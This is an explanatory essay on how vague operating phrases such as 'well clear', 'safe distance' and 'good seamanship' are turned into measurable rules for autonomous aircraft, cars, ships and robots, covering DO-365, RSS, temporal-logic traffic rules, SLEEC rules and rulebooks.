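The driver who stopped outside the village would not go in if there were "far fewer" people about than usual. An autonomous truck cannot apply that rule until somebody decides how many fewer. Operating rules are full of similar phrases, such as "safe distance", "reasonable speed" and, at sea, "good seamanship". Trained people judge these by eye and mostly agree closely enough to stay out of each other's way. For a machine to apply one, somebody has to choose a quantity it can measure and the value at which acceptable becomes unacceptable.

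Aviation has an unusually well-documented example. Under the US federal *Right-of-way rules* (eCFR), a pilot who has to give way to another aircraft "may not pass over, under, or ahead of it unless well clear". The rule gives no distance. *Establishing a Risk-Based Separation Standard for Unmanned Aircraft Self Separation* (Weibel, Edwards and Fernandes, 2011) suggests that this was probably intentional, to leave room for pilots' judgement.

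An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot aboard to watch for other aircraft, so it relies on a detect-and-avoid system, which finds them and then either steers away by itself or advises a remote pilot. Its designers need to know how far it must stay from other aircraft, and its testers need to know what counts as a failure.

In an early attempt to define "well clear", experts at a workshop sponsored by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took it to mean far enough apart that neither aircraft would need to start a manoeuvre to avoid a collision. Weibel and colleagues found this definition hard to use because it depends on the aircraft's equipment. Many airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells the pilot to climb or descend when a collision looks close. If "well clear" depends on when TCAS would act, its meaning changes whenever engineers change TCAS.

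### Choosing a risk, then a distance

Weibel and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory proposed treating the edge of "well clear" as the point where the risk of collision first becomes unacceptable. To find it, they generated ten million pairs of flight paths from a statistical model of US air traffic, which other researchers had built from a year of radar data. In each simulation, the two aircraft started about three nautical miles apart and neither tried to avoid the other. The team counted a near mid-air collision whenever the aircraft passed within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

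They could then work out, for any position of the other aircraft, how often an encounter that passed through it ended in a near collision. With the other aircraft 4,000 feet straight ahead at the same height, the risk was 10%. It fell to 5% at about 8,000 feet in front of the aircraft, but at only 3,000 feet to each side and behind.

The team proposed the 5% line as a preliminary boundary, mainly because it was the lowest risk that their simulations could map reliably. They left the acceptable level for a later safety analysis. A simulation can convert a risk into a distance, but it can't determine which risk is acceptable. The conversion also depends on the simulation's assumptions. The simulated aircraft flew like existing crewed aircraft, even where a drone might be slower, and the team did not include the danger from turbulent air behind a large aircraft.

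The work then passed to the Science and Research Panel, a group of experts who advised the FAA, NASA and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security (K&L Gates, *Safe Separation*). The panel coordinated studies by NASA, Lincoln Laboratory and the Air Force Research Laboratory. *Characteristics of a Well Clear Definition and Alerting Criteria* (Johnson, Mueller and Santiago, 2015) compared three candidate definitions, two from the panel and one from RTCA, which develops US performance standards for aviation equipment.

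| Candidate | Time to closest approach | Time until both are at the same height | Horizontal distance | Vertical distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, wide | 30 s | 20 s | 6,000 ft | 475 ft |
| Panel, tall | 35 s | not used | 4,000 ft | 700 ft |
| RTCA | 35 s | not used | 4,000 ft | 450 ft |

The panel tuned both of its candidates so that, if an aircraft crossed the boundary and neither side acted, the chance of a near collision would be 1.5%. RTCA's candidate is the taller of the panel's two, with its height cut from 700 feet to 450. Air traffic controllers accept 500 feet of vertical separation between an aircraft flying by instruments and one flying by sight. An uncrewed aircraft could therefore violate a 700-foot limit while a controller considered it properly separated.

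RTCA's numbers became the agreed definition after the panel heard from RTCA and the FAA. So the 450 feet was chosen to fit what controllers already do, and the 1.5% calculation does not directly support it. An aircraft that enters the smaller zone presumably has a more than 1.5% chance of a near collision, since it is already closer. That extra risk may be reasonable to accept for a rule that does not treat ordinary traffic as a string of violations, but accepting it was a choice, and someone who saw only the final number would not know that.

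### The definition at work

RTCA put the definition in its standard for detect-and-avoid systems, DO-365, which it published in 2017. (It has revised the standard since. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (2026) links to revision C.) Thipphavong, Cone and Lee (2017), in *Ensuring Interoperability between UAS Detect-and-Avoid and Manned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, set out the three conditions. An uncrewed aircraft has stopped being well clear of another aircraft only when all of these are true at once:

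- The two are within 450 feet of each other vertically.
- If they hold their present courses and speeds, they will pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally.
- A quantity called modified tau is between 0 and 35 seconds.

Modified tau is an estimate of the time left until the aircraft are closest. Engineers borrowed it from TCAS. With r for the horizontal distance between the aircraft, c for the speed at which that distance is shrinking, and D for a fixed distance of 4,000 feet, the formula is

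τ = (r² − D²) / (r × c)

τ counts as zero when the aircraft are already within D of each other, and as infinite when they are further apart than D and not closing.

Suppose another aircraft is 15,000 feet away and closing at 400 feet per second. Then r² is 225 million, D² is 16 million, and the difference is 209 million. Dividing by 15,000 × 400, or 6 million, gives a τ of 34.8 seconds, which is just inside the limit. One second earlier, at 15,400 feet, τ was 35.9 seconds and the uncrewed aircraft was still well clear. It would also be well clear at 15,000 feet if the other aircraft were 500 feet higher, or on course to pass a mile to one side.

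The formula includes D because simply dividing the distance by the closing speed can overstate the time available when two aircraft fly side by side. If they are 4,100 feet apart and drifting together at 10 feet per second, simple division gives 410 seconds, but if one turns towards the other, the time could shrink to a few seconds. With D in the formula, τ is 19.8 seconds even before the turn.

The definition works less well for aircraft that are climbing or descending. Suppose one is descending towards the drone at 2,000 feet per minute. The panel's wide candidate included a limit of 20 seconds until both aircraft were at the same height, and this aircraft would reach that limit while still 667 feet above the drone. The adopted definition has no such limit, so the vertical condition isn't met until the aircraft is 450 feet above the drone, 13.5 seconds before it reaches the same height.

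An agreed definition of "well clear" lets people count violations and check software against it, which the words "unless well clear" alone would not allow. Thipphavong and colleagues cite an estimate that, without detect-and-avoid systems, uncrewed aircraft would lose separation from small crewed aircraft about once every 50 flight hours. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) uses a well-clear test based on a similar definition as a case study in proving that monitoring software does what its designers specified.

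### What pilots had meant by it

Nobody can check the numbers against the original meaning of "well clear", which was whatever pilots judged it to be, but researchers can ask pilots. For *Well Clear*, a master's thesis at San José State University, Ott (2014) had airline and private pilots watch a traffic display in a simulator. Other aircraft approached on a collision course from one of eight directions, and the pilots clicked a mouse when they felt an aircraft was no longer well clear.

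The pilots clicked an average of 38 seconds before the collision when the other aircraft came from straight ahead, and 149 seconds before when it came from directly behind. The average distances were about 35,700 feet for aircraft ahead and 15,600 feet for aircraft behind. Ott concluded that pilots think in terms of time for traffic ahead and distance for traffic behind.

These averages allow a rough comparison with the adopted definition. They imply a closing speed of about 940 feet per second from ahead, at which τ reaches 35 seconds when the aircraft are some 33,400 feet apart. That is close to where the pilots clicked. From behind, the closing speed is only about 104 feet per second, and τ does not reach 35 seconds until the gap is down to about 6,200 feet. The pilots wanted two and a half times as much. So the formula matches their judgement fairly well for aircraft they are flying towards,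 and allows much closer approaches from behind than they liked. (The averages mix runs at different speeds, so none of this is exact.)

The pilots also disagreed with one another, so no single limit could have matched all their judgements. Private pilots set a wider boundary than airline pilots in every direction, and both groups moved it outwards when their own aircraft was flying faster. Most said the vertical limit should be 1,000 feet, more than double the 450 feet in DO-365. About three-quarters said that "well clear" differs from similar terms because it varies from person to person.

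These results deserve limited weight. The pilots had a display but no view outside, and most of the private pilots had never used such a display, which may have made them more cautious. Their comfort is also different from safety, but it still matters, since Johnson and colleagues mention a principle that separation should be large enough not to alarm nearby pilots who are avoiding traffic by eye. An uncrewed aircraft that approaches a crewed one from behind to a distance of 7,000 feet may meet the standard and still frighten the pilot into a sudden turn.

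### A safe gap between cars

German traffic regulations, for example, contain a similar phrase. Drivers must generally stay far enough back to be able to stop even if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. That distance depends on how suddenly that vehicle brakes and how quickly the driver reacts, and the regulations specify neither.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed an answer for machines that they called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. They worked at Mobileye, an Intel company that develops driving technology, and wanted minimum requirements that every self-driving car could be checked against. The rule for following another car assumes the worst that could reasonably happen. The car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes some time to respond, even speeds up during that time, and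 then brakes only moderately. The smallest safe gap, d, is the one that just avoids a collision:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

The symbols mean:

- vᵣ is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate while it is responding.
- b is the least braking the rear car will apply once it has responded.
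- B is the hardest braking the front car might apply.

The terms with ρ alone give the distance the rear car covers while responding. The next term is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, d is zero.

In this example, both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The rear car takes 1 second to respond, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that second, and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The formula gives 30 + 1 + 128 − 56.25, or about 103 metres. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different distances.

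| Assumption changed | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 103 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 60 m |
| Rear car responds in half a second | 79 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 114 m |

Sixty metres is the two-second gap that many driving instructors teach, while 103 metres is nearly three and a half seconds. An engineer who writes 4 instead of 6 is making a decision about traffic policy, probably without noticing, because the gap affects everyone on the road. If each car is 5 metres long and keeps a 60-metre gap, one lane can carry about 1,660 cars an hour. With a 103-metre gap, it can carry about 1,000. Other drivers will also pull into the longer gap, and the self-driving car will have to drop back each time.

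*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof, checked by the theorem-proving program KeYmaera X, that cars following the rule do not run into the car ahead if the rule's assumptions hold. It also examines whether the gap is larger than necessary and extends the safety proof to code that could run in a simulator. The proof no longer applies if the front car hits a stationary lorry, because the car then decelerates at far more than the assumed maximum of 8 m/s². In Zave and Jackson's formula, the front car's maximum braking belongs to K, the statements about the world, and a proof cannot show that those statements are true.

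Physics cannot settle all the values either. RSS is meant to allow assertive driving while ruling out aggressive driving, and *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that the line between the two depends fundamentally on what a particular society accepts. A merge that seems normal in one city might seem aggressive in another.

IEEE, the engineering association, has published a standard on assumptions of this kind, IEEE 2846. IEEE's *working group materials* point out that human drivers also rely on assumptions about what other people will do. Drivers build these up from experience and never need to write them down. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), the binding part of the standard is a minimum set of assumptions about how other road users, including pedestrians and cyclists, might foreseeably move in an initial set of common scenarios. Developers have to consider these assumptions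 in whatever safety model they use, whether RSS or another.

So a developer must account for the car in front braking, but chooses how hard to assume it will brake. A companion document, IEEE (2024), describes ways to find suitable values for a situation, update them as the situation changes, and check them against the safety model's resulting behaviour. IEEE's working group cautions that following this advice does not guarantee a safe system. Two companies could both comply with the standard and still keep gaps of 60 and 103 metres on the same road, so anyone comparing their cars would need to know the values each company chose. The standard dates from 2022, and IEEE now lists an approved amendment from 2025 and no further projects under way in the working group.

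### Traffic rules as formulas

The RSS formula applies at a single moment, but many traffic rules concern the order of events, such as signalling before a lane change. Researchers write these in temporal logic, a formal language with operators for words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Some versions add time limits in seconds. A rule about following distance might look like this:

always (A is behind B in the same lane, and B has not cut in during the last 3 seconds → the gap from A to B is at least d)

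Without the exemption for cutting in, A would break the rule as soon as another driver pulled in ahead. The exemption is common sense, so a driving instructor might never think to mention it. It also adds another number to the rule, because somebody has to decide how long A gets to drop back, in this case three seconds.

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) describes published traffic rules as too fuzzy for machines. It proposes a method for turning a legal study of the rules into formulas, provides a set for dual carriageways, and tests it on a public dataset. Sebastian Maierhofer and colleagues wrote temporal-logic versions of the rules for interstate motorways in 2020 and for intersections in 2022. Later work, such as *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), draws on both.

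Only some traffic rules have been formalised so far. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) reviews earlier projects, including one that formalised a single rule on safe distance and another that formalised three German rules on overtaking. It found only one project that dealt with junctions. Language models may make translation faster. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, lists TR2MTL, which uses a language model to turn traffic rules into temporal logic. Somebody who knows the law would still have to check that a limit such as three seconds is right.

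Once a rule is a formula, researchers can run it over recordings of real traffic and count how many human drivers break it. The count is useful, but the percentage of drivers who violate a safe-distance rule means little without the values used to calculate that distance. For example, a driver might follow another car at 30 metres per second with a gap of 40 metres. If d comes from the RSS formula with the values used above, and the rear car is assumed to brake at 8 m/s², d is 39 metres and the driver complies with the rule. If the assumed braking is 6 m/s², d is 60 metres and the same driver violates it.

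If most drivers in a recording break a formal rule but hardly any crash, the formula may be stricter than the law as courts and police apply it. Or drivers may be following too closely and avoiding crashes only because the car in front seldom brakes at full force. The recording looks the same in both cases, so a lawyer has to settle the first possibility and a safety analyst the second. Programmes shouldn't loosen a formula just so that most drivers pass, because the recording includes both careful and careless drivers, and a machine may be held to the standard of a careful one. But if nearly everybody breaks a rule, a car that obeys it may surprise the drivers behind.

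### What a fixed number leaves out

Many operators will object that a number leaves out the context that made the phrase useful. A pilot might give extra room to a trainee who is flying unsteadily, or to a glider that can't climb out of the way. The formula for τ gives both the same value as an airliner at the same distance and closing speed. A single cut-off also exaggerates small differences, since an aircraft with 451 feet of vertical separation is well clear and one with 449 feet may not be.

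Designers can restore some context by letting the limit depend on the situation. τ already accounts for closing speed, so it suits head-on traffic better than a fixed distance would. Definitions also differ by aircraft type. AOPA's *safe separation defined* reports that the panel's working definition for encounters between small drones and crewed aircraft was 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically. In *An Exploratory Evaluation of UAS Detect and Avoid Operations*, Rorie, Monk and colleagues tested detect-and-avoid systems near airports, where aircraft routinely fly closer together.

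These variations do not always reflect differences in danger. *Defining Well Clear Separation for Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operating with Non-cooperative Aircraft* compares four candidate definitions for encounters with aircraft that do not broadcast their position. The uncrewed aircraft has to find these with its own sensors, and sensors light enough for a smaller aircraft have a shorter range. One definition for such encounters is a cylinder with a radius of 2,200 feet and no time limit. Hitting an aircraft without a transmitter is no less dangerous, but the smaller zone makes the requirement easier to meet with the equipment available, which amounts to weakening R. This may well be justified, but the people who accept the risk should know why the zone was made smaller.

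A variation can also have little evidence behind it. The ASSURE research project *Validate sUAS Well Clear Requirements* notes that the thresholds for small drones are often based on simulations in which nobody takes avoiding action. When the project began, nobody had assessed the thresholds as a whole against the right-of-way rules, the limits of sensors, or what other pilots will accept.

Another approach is to add a margin, so that the system acts before it reaches the limit, which marks the point of failure. Thipphavong and colleagues modelled a warning that used about 4,560 feet instead of 4,000 and looked 40 seconds ahead. Twenty-five of those seconds came from the draft standard's minimum for warnings, and the other 15 allowed for aircraft that do not fly quite as predicted. Margins compensate for errors in measurement and prediction, but they do not help with the wobbling trainee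 unless someone has programmed the system to recognise one. A wider margin also produces more warnings about aircraft that would have passed safely.

The same study shows that a definition depends on more than its numbers. When an uncrewed aircraft gets close to a crewed one, its system has to stop recommending climbs and descents, in case the other pilot has just received the same instruction from TCAS. A draft rule applied this restriction when the aircraft would soon be at the same height *and* would pass close together vertically. Experts confirmed that the "and" left out some situations in which TCAS would act. After comparing the options in 1.3 million simulated encounters, NASA recommended a version that used "or" and the current vertical gap, and RTCA's committee accepted it. The thresholds stayed at 50 seconds and 800 feet.

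Finally, people can revise a number as they gain experience. Collisions are too rare to learn from quickly, but operators can record every time an aircraft loses separation or turns away from another that was never a danger. If most of the recorded events are unnecessary turns, the limit or the margin may be too wide. But aircraft that always stay 4,000 feet apart provide no evidence about whether 3,000 feet would be safe, so any reduction still depends on simulation.

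Inside Unmanned Systems' *A Risk-Based Approach* reports that an FAA advisory committee went further and proposed replacing "well clear" in the rule with "adequate separation", so that the distance could vary with the situation, and judging aircraft by whether the collision risk is acceptable for the airspace. Weibel and colleagues had mentioned a similar idea in 2011, in which an aircraft calculates its collision risk directly and keeps it low without using a fixed boundary. A risk model can bring more context into the decision, but the decision is harder for an outsider to check, and "adequate" still has to be defined with a number, as "well clear" did.

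The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule, for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight, relies partly on making other aircraft easier to detect. Under the August 2025 proposal, a drone would have to yield to any crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position (Federal Register, 2026). A crewed aircraft that does not broadcast would have to yield to the drone, except when taking off or landing, in the controlled airspace around busier airports, or over the most densely populated areas. This would simplify the drone's task, but pilots without transmitters would have the harder task of spotting a small drone by eye. The FAA received about 3,100 comments, more than half of which discussed right of way, and it reopened that subject for comment in January 2026.

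Officials have also worried about fixing too much in writing. In July 2026, the Transportation Department's chief of staff, Pete Meachum, said the department had held back the Part 108 rule partly to avoid locking itself into today's technology, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. He added that the final version would be very close to what the public had already seen. In early December, AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that the rule had been under White House review since July 10 and that the FAA had until December 7 to issue it.

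## Writing rules that have exceptions and conflicts

Once a rule has a number in it, a machine can follow it exactly, but the rule's writers don't always intend exact obedience. People who write professional rules expect trained readers to notice when following one would be foolish. The US military includes this expectation in its definition of doctrine as fundamental principles that guide its forces' actions and are authoritative but require judgement in application. Under its joint publications, commanders are to follow doctrine unless, in their judgement, exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise.

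The crew of the army supply truck know from doctrine that they should keep moving where they can. They also know that this doesn't mean driving through a funeral. A designer who copies only the principle into a specification leaves out that exception.

### A rule about departing from the rules

The international collision regulations, known as COLREG, set out which ship gives way to which, but they also provide for exceptions. Under Rule 2(a), as printed in *COLREG* (2026), a captain or crew that obeys the other rules can still be at fault for neglecting a precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen" or by the special circumstances of the case. Rule 2(b) requires mariners to take account of special circumstances, including the limitations of the vessels involved, that may make it necessary to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger.

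Navigation rules can conflict when as few as three ships meet. When two power-driven ships are crossing, the one with the other on its right must keep out of the way, and the other must hold its course and speed. If a ship is on a collision course with one ship approaching from its right and another from its left, it must manoeuvre for the first and hold its course and speed for the second, and it can't do both. The crossing rule applies to ships in pairs and doesn't rank one pair above another.

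A good officer usually sees this coming and slows down early, before either duty applies. *Good Seamanship*, a 1937 U.S. Naval Institute article, defines the obligation of good seamanship as following the recognised practice of skilled seamen. The obligation holds whether the mariner is acting under a specific rule or under special circumstances, and it can cover conduct that led up to the dangerous situation. Software that applies no rules until there is a risk of collision will therefore miss part of what Rule 2 requires.

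Marine Link, a trade publication, describes quantifying the ordinary practice of seamen as the final challenge for autonomous ships that must comply with COLREG, because key terms are undefined and their meaning often depends on how the ships are approaching each other. Some of the expected behaviour also relies on information that is hard to sense. US courts have held ships liable for collisions after their crews failed to monitor the radio and answer calls, and nobody yet knows whether speech recognition would satisfy a court.

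The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026. Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, these ships should comply with COLREG, so Rule 2 applies to them as well. The Code defines 44 terms, but the ordinary practice of seamen is not among them. It does add some conditions for avoiding collisions. A manoeuvre should be timely, stay within safe operating limits, and not create another situation that presents an intolerable risk. (The Code defines an intolerable risk as one that is neither negligible nor tolerable, which won't help a programmer much.)

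The Code relies on people for anything the software cannot judge. Each ship should have a human master, aboard or ashore, with the means to intervene, and the navigation system should allow an immediate override. *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Friedman, 2026) questions whether any function can be completely autonomous under a code that also requires human oversight. It was based on an advanced draft, but the final text keeps both provisions.

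The arrangement makes sense for Rule 2 because the decision to break a rule stays with someone trained to make it. But the Code recommends giving operators "ample time" to understand a situation before they take control, and Rule 2(b) is about immediate danger. A master ashore who learns of the problem when the ships are two minutes apart may have too little time to use their authority to depart from the rules.

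The Code came into force on 1 July 2026, but compliance is voluntary, as the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) explains. A mandatory version should follow by July 2030 and take effect in January 2032, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations called that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. Governments plan to gather experience with the voluntary version first, and in December 2026 the committee will start work on a framework for doing so. It would be worth collecting every case in which a master overrode the software to depart from a rule, because those cases would begin a written account of ordinary practice.

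### One speed limit and many programs

Speed limits look much easier to automate than seamanship. Breaking many of them is a strict-liability offence, so a prosecutor does not have to prove what the driver knew or intended. *Strict-ish liability?*, a Practical Ethics commentary from Oxford, notes that such laws seem the most suitable for turning into code.

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti gave programmers the same speed limits and the same record of a car's speed on a real drive, and asked each to write a program that would issue tickets. Some were told to enforce the letter of the law and others its intent. The programs issued very different numbers of tickets. Hartzog and Conti presented the paper at Stanford Law School in April 2013, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013).

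This can happen without anyone making a mistake. Suppose a recorder takes one reading a second, and a car in a 30 mph zone spends 300 seconds at 31 to 34 mph, in three stretches separated by brief dips to 30.

| What the programmer decides | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above the limit is an offence | 300 |
| Every continuous stretch above the limit is an offence | 3 |
| One journey through the zone can earn only one ticket | 1 |
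| Up to 5 mph over the limit is tolerable | 0 |

The statute sets the limit at 30 and may not cover anything in the left-hand column. Police officers have always decided those matters themselves. They let small excesses go, treat a few minutes of speeding as one offence, and perhaps make allowances for a driver who is still slowing down after leaving a faster road. Lawmakers could leave these details out as long as officers wrote the tickets.

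Without officers, someone else has to make those decisions, and in the experiment programmers with no legal training made them. Telling programmers to follow the law's intent doesn't give them an officer's habits. Each has to guess at a sensible tolerance, which then applies identically to every driver. Hartzog remarked in Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) that converting even a simple law is "significantly more complicated than one thought".

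The programmers also worked alone, while a real project would have had meetings, legal advice and complaints from drivers ticketed hundreds of times. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how many readings one short rule allows than of what a police force would deploy. One group worked from a detailed, legally reviewed specification, and its programs produced more consistent results, though they still differed.

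### Too much detail and too little

The Department of Defense's robot arm has to grasp a tool while avoiding other objects. If its engineers ban all contact, the rule contradicts the order to grasp, but if they only list forbidden objects, the arm can still knock over a cup of coffee that nobody listed.

A requirement as general as "the arm shall grasp tools safely" avoids both problems, but a tester can't show that any arm has failed it. The Department of Defense says that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad or too narrow, as well as inconsistent, subjective or untestable, and lists these faults among its main difficulties.

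If the engineers follow the guidebook's advice and spell out when each action is right or wrong, they might write these rules:

- The gripper may touch the tool that the operator has selected, with no more than a stated force.
- No part of the arm may touch anything else. If it does, the arm stops and backs away along the path it came by.
- If the arm can't reach the tool without touching something else, it stops and reports what is in the way.

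The tool is now an explicit exception, which removes the contradiction. The ban covers everything not on a short list of permissions, so it protects the coffee cup even though nobody thought of it. If the engineers forget a permission, the arm stops unnecessarily, whereas a forgotten prohibition would have let it hit something.

A robotic arm that may move only the objects it has permission to move will stop and report a loose cable, perhaps twenty times a day, where a person would push it aside without thinking. Someone will soon want to add a permission for cables, and then an exception for cables that carry mains current.

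### When, then, unless

A group of philosophers, lawyers and engineers has developed a notation for rules that grow in this way. They call them SLEEC rules, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Beverley Townsend and colleagues set out the method in 2022, in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*. Specialists start from a broad principle such as privacy or autonomy, write a default rule for the machine, and then look for circumstances in which the default would be wrong. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the general form, with C for a condition and O for an obligation:

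when C₀ then O₀, unless C₁ in which case O₁, unless C₂ in which case O₂

*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives the example of a robot that helps someone at home. The robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to. If the user is undressed, it refuses and explains why, but if the user is also highly distressed, it opens them anyway.

"Unless" needs more care than it seems to. Logicians often treat "P unless Q" as "P or Q, or both". On that reading, "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" remains true if the robot opens them on an undressed user, because both halves then hold. The words "in which case" are there to close this gap. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* goes further and recommends replacing "unless" with a chain of "if" and "else if". For the curtains to work as intended, the robot has to check the last exception first:

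1. If the user asks and is highly distressed, open the curtains.
2. Otherwise, if the user asks and is undressed, refuse and explain.
3. Otherwise, if the user asks, open the curtains.

If steps 1 and 2 were swapped, a user who was both distressed and undressed would get a refusal. The chain also shows that someone decided distress matters more than modesty, and a carer who disagrees can point to the line in question.

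Sinem Getir Yaman and colleagues turned the notation into a small programming language so that software can check sets of rules. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes the language's two building blocks, events and measures. An event, such as a smoke alarm going off, happens at an instant. A measure, such as whether the user is busy, is a value the machine can read at any time. Rules can also carry deadlines.

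*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) gives rules for ALMI, an assistive robot. When a smoke alarm sounds, ALMI must call emergency support within two minutes. When a person is on the floor, it must call within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call within that time.

Rules that are each reasonable alone can still conflict. Suppose someone falls at noon and tells the robot not to call anybody, and one rule then forbids the robot to call before 12.04. If a smoke alarm goes off at 12.01, another rule requires it to call by 12.03, so it has to break one of the two. The language's users call this a situational conflict, because it arises only in some circumstances. In a vacuous conflict, triggering a certain rule always forces the robot to break that rule or another.

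A checker finds such cases by searching for a sequence of events and responses that triggers the rules and satisfies them all. If none exists, the rules conflict. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) shows that this kind of reasoning can be done with ordinary SAT solvers, which are programs that look for a way to make a set of logical conditions true together. A tool called LEGOS-SLEEC can check ALMI's rules, and for several kinds of problem it translates the proof back into the rule language so that a lawyer or a nurse can follow what went wrong.

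The same search finds redundant rules. If someone adds a rule that the robot must call within five minutes of a smoke alarm, the checker can report that the two-minute rule already guarantees this. The extra rule is harmless at first, but someone may later relax the two-minute limit to ten minutes without realising that a five-minute limit is still in force elsewhere.

Passing the check is a fairly weak guarantee, though. If the smoke alarm sounds at 12.03 instead of 12.01, the deadline becomes 12.05, so the robot can obey both rules by waiting until the ban ends at 12.04 and then calling. The rules don't conflict, but they allow the robot to stand in a smoky house for a minute without calling for help.

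A single rule can cause a worse problem without conflicting with any other. An unconscious person on the floor cannot assent, so if the robot records silence as a lack of assent, the rule forbids it to call for help for the first four minutes, when help may matter most. Whoever wrote the rule presumably had in mind a conscious person who says no. A consistency checker would not flag the rule, because nothing contradicts it. A nurse would probably spot the problem in seconds, which is a good reason to translate everything back into language that nurses can read.

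Sometimes no set of rules will work. In the ALMI work, developers settle the robot's abilities and its rules together, and if they can't reach a stable combination, they should conclude that a compliant robot isn't feasible. For example, a robot that can't tell whether its user is undressed can't apply the curtain rule, however well it is written.

### Ranking the rules

SLEEC rules resolve conflicts one at a time, inside the rules. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Andrea Censi and colleagues, 2019) instead proposes keeping the rules for self-driving cars simple and ranking them.

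In a rulebook, every rule is a function that takes a complete course of action and returns a number for how badly it breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. A ranking then puts some rules above others. Course x is at least as good as course y if the following holds for every rule r:

if r(x) > r(y), then some rule r′ ranked above r has r′(x) < r′(y)

So x may do worse than y on some rule only if it does better on a more important one.

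The supply truck from the earlier example is now stuck behind a broken-down car on a road with a solid centre line. The car's driver is standing on the verge. The army ranks hitting people as the most serious violation, then crossing a solid line, then arriving late.

| Course of action | Speed at which it hits someone | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the car to be moved | 0 | 0 | 40 min |
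| Pull out round the car | 0 | 30 m | 1 min |
| Squeeze past on the verge | 10 km/h | 0 | 0 |

Driving on the verge does worse on the top rule than waiting or pulling out, and arriving on time can't make up for that. The rulebook correctly rejects this option without needing a clause about verges. But it also ranks waiting above pulling out, because it treats driving 30 metres over the line as worse than any delay. The truck therefore sits there for 40 minutes while the hospital runs short of supplies. Most drivers would check that the road ahead was clear and go round.

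If the army ranks punctuality above the rule against crossing the line instead, the truck will cross the line to save a single second. In a strict ranking, even the smallest violation of the higher rule outweighs any violation of the lower one. One fix is to split the lateness rule in two, ranking "no more than 15 minutes late" above the line rule and "not late at all" below it. The truck then goes round a car that would hold it up for 40 minutes but waits behind one that will move in ten. Another fix is to combine lateness and line crossing into one weighted score, which requires someone to decide how many metres of line crossing equal a minute of lateness.

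The ranking may also be incomplete. If nobody has ranked noise near houses against lateness, and one route is quieter while the other is faster, the rulebook does not determine which to take. Censi and colleagues intended this as an advantage, because a regulator can fix the order of the safety rules, and a manufacturer or another country can later rank more of the other rules without changing that order.

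All the scores are predictions, however. The zero for hitting someone while pulling out is justified only if the truck's sensors reach far enough along the other lane. If they don't, the score is a guess, and how well the top rule works depends on how accurate that guess is.

Navies have used simpler rules of this kind for decades. Crews on warships with the US-designed Aegis combat system can load "doctrine statements", which pair conditions with actions. The conditions concern what the sensors have detected, such as an object's speed, height and distance, and the action may be to identify the object, alert someone or, in some settings, engage it. These rules are practical partly because the ship can measure the conditions. Officers also decide when to activate each statement and when to turn it off, so they remain responsible for exceptions that no statement covers. Doctrine statements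 are therefore better evidence for automating the rules than for automating the judgement about when they apply.

### Exceptions to the exceptions

One way to fix the rule about the person on the floor is to have the robot call for help if the person doesn't answer. But some people who don't answer are deaf, or are doing yoga with headphones on, so perhaps the robot should first touch them on the shoulder, unless they may have injured their neck. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart and the computer scientist John McCarthy gave different reasons why this kind of list has no end.

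In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. An ordinary car is clearly a vehicle, but it is less clear whether a bicycle or a toy car with an electric motor is one. Hart called this the open texture of law. He argued that it arises because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and, as a result, haven't fully decided what they want. Until someone brings a toy car to the park, nobody has had to weigh a child's pleasure against the quiet of the park. Even a perfect interview with the lawmakers would not uncover the missing part of the rule, because no one has decided it yet.

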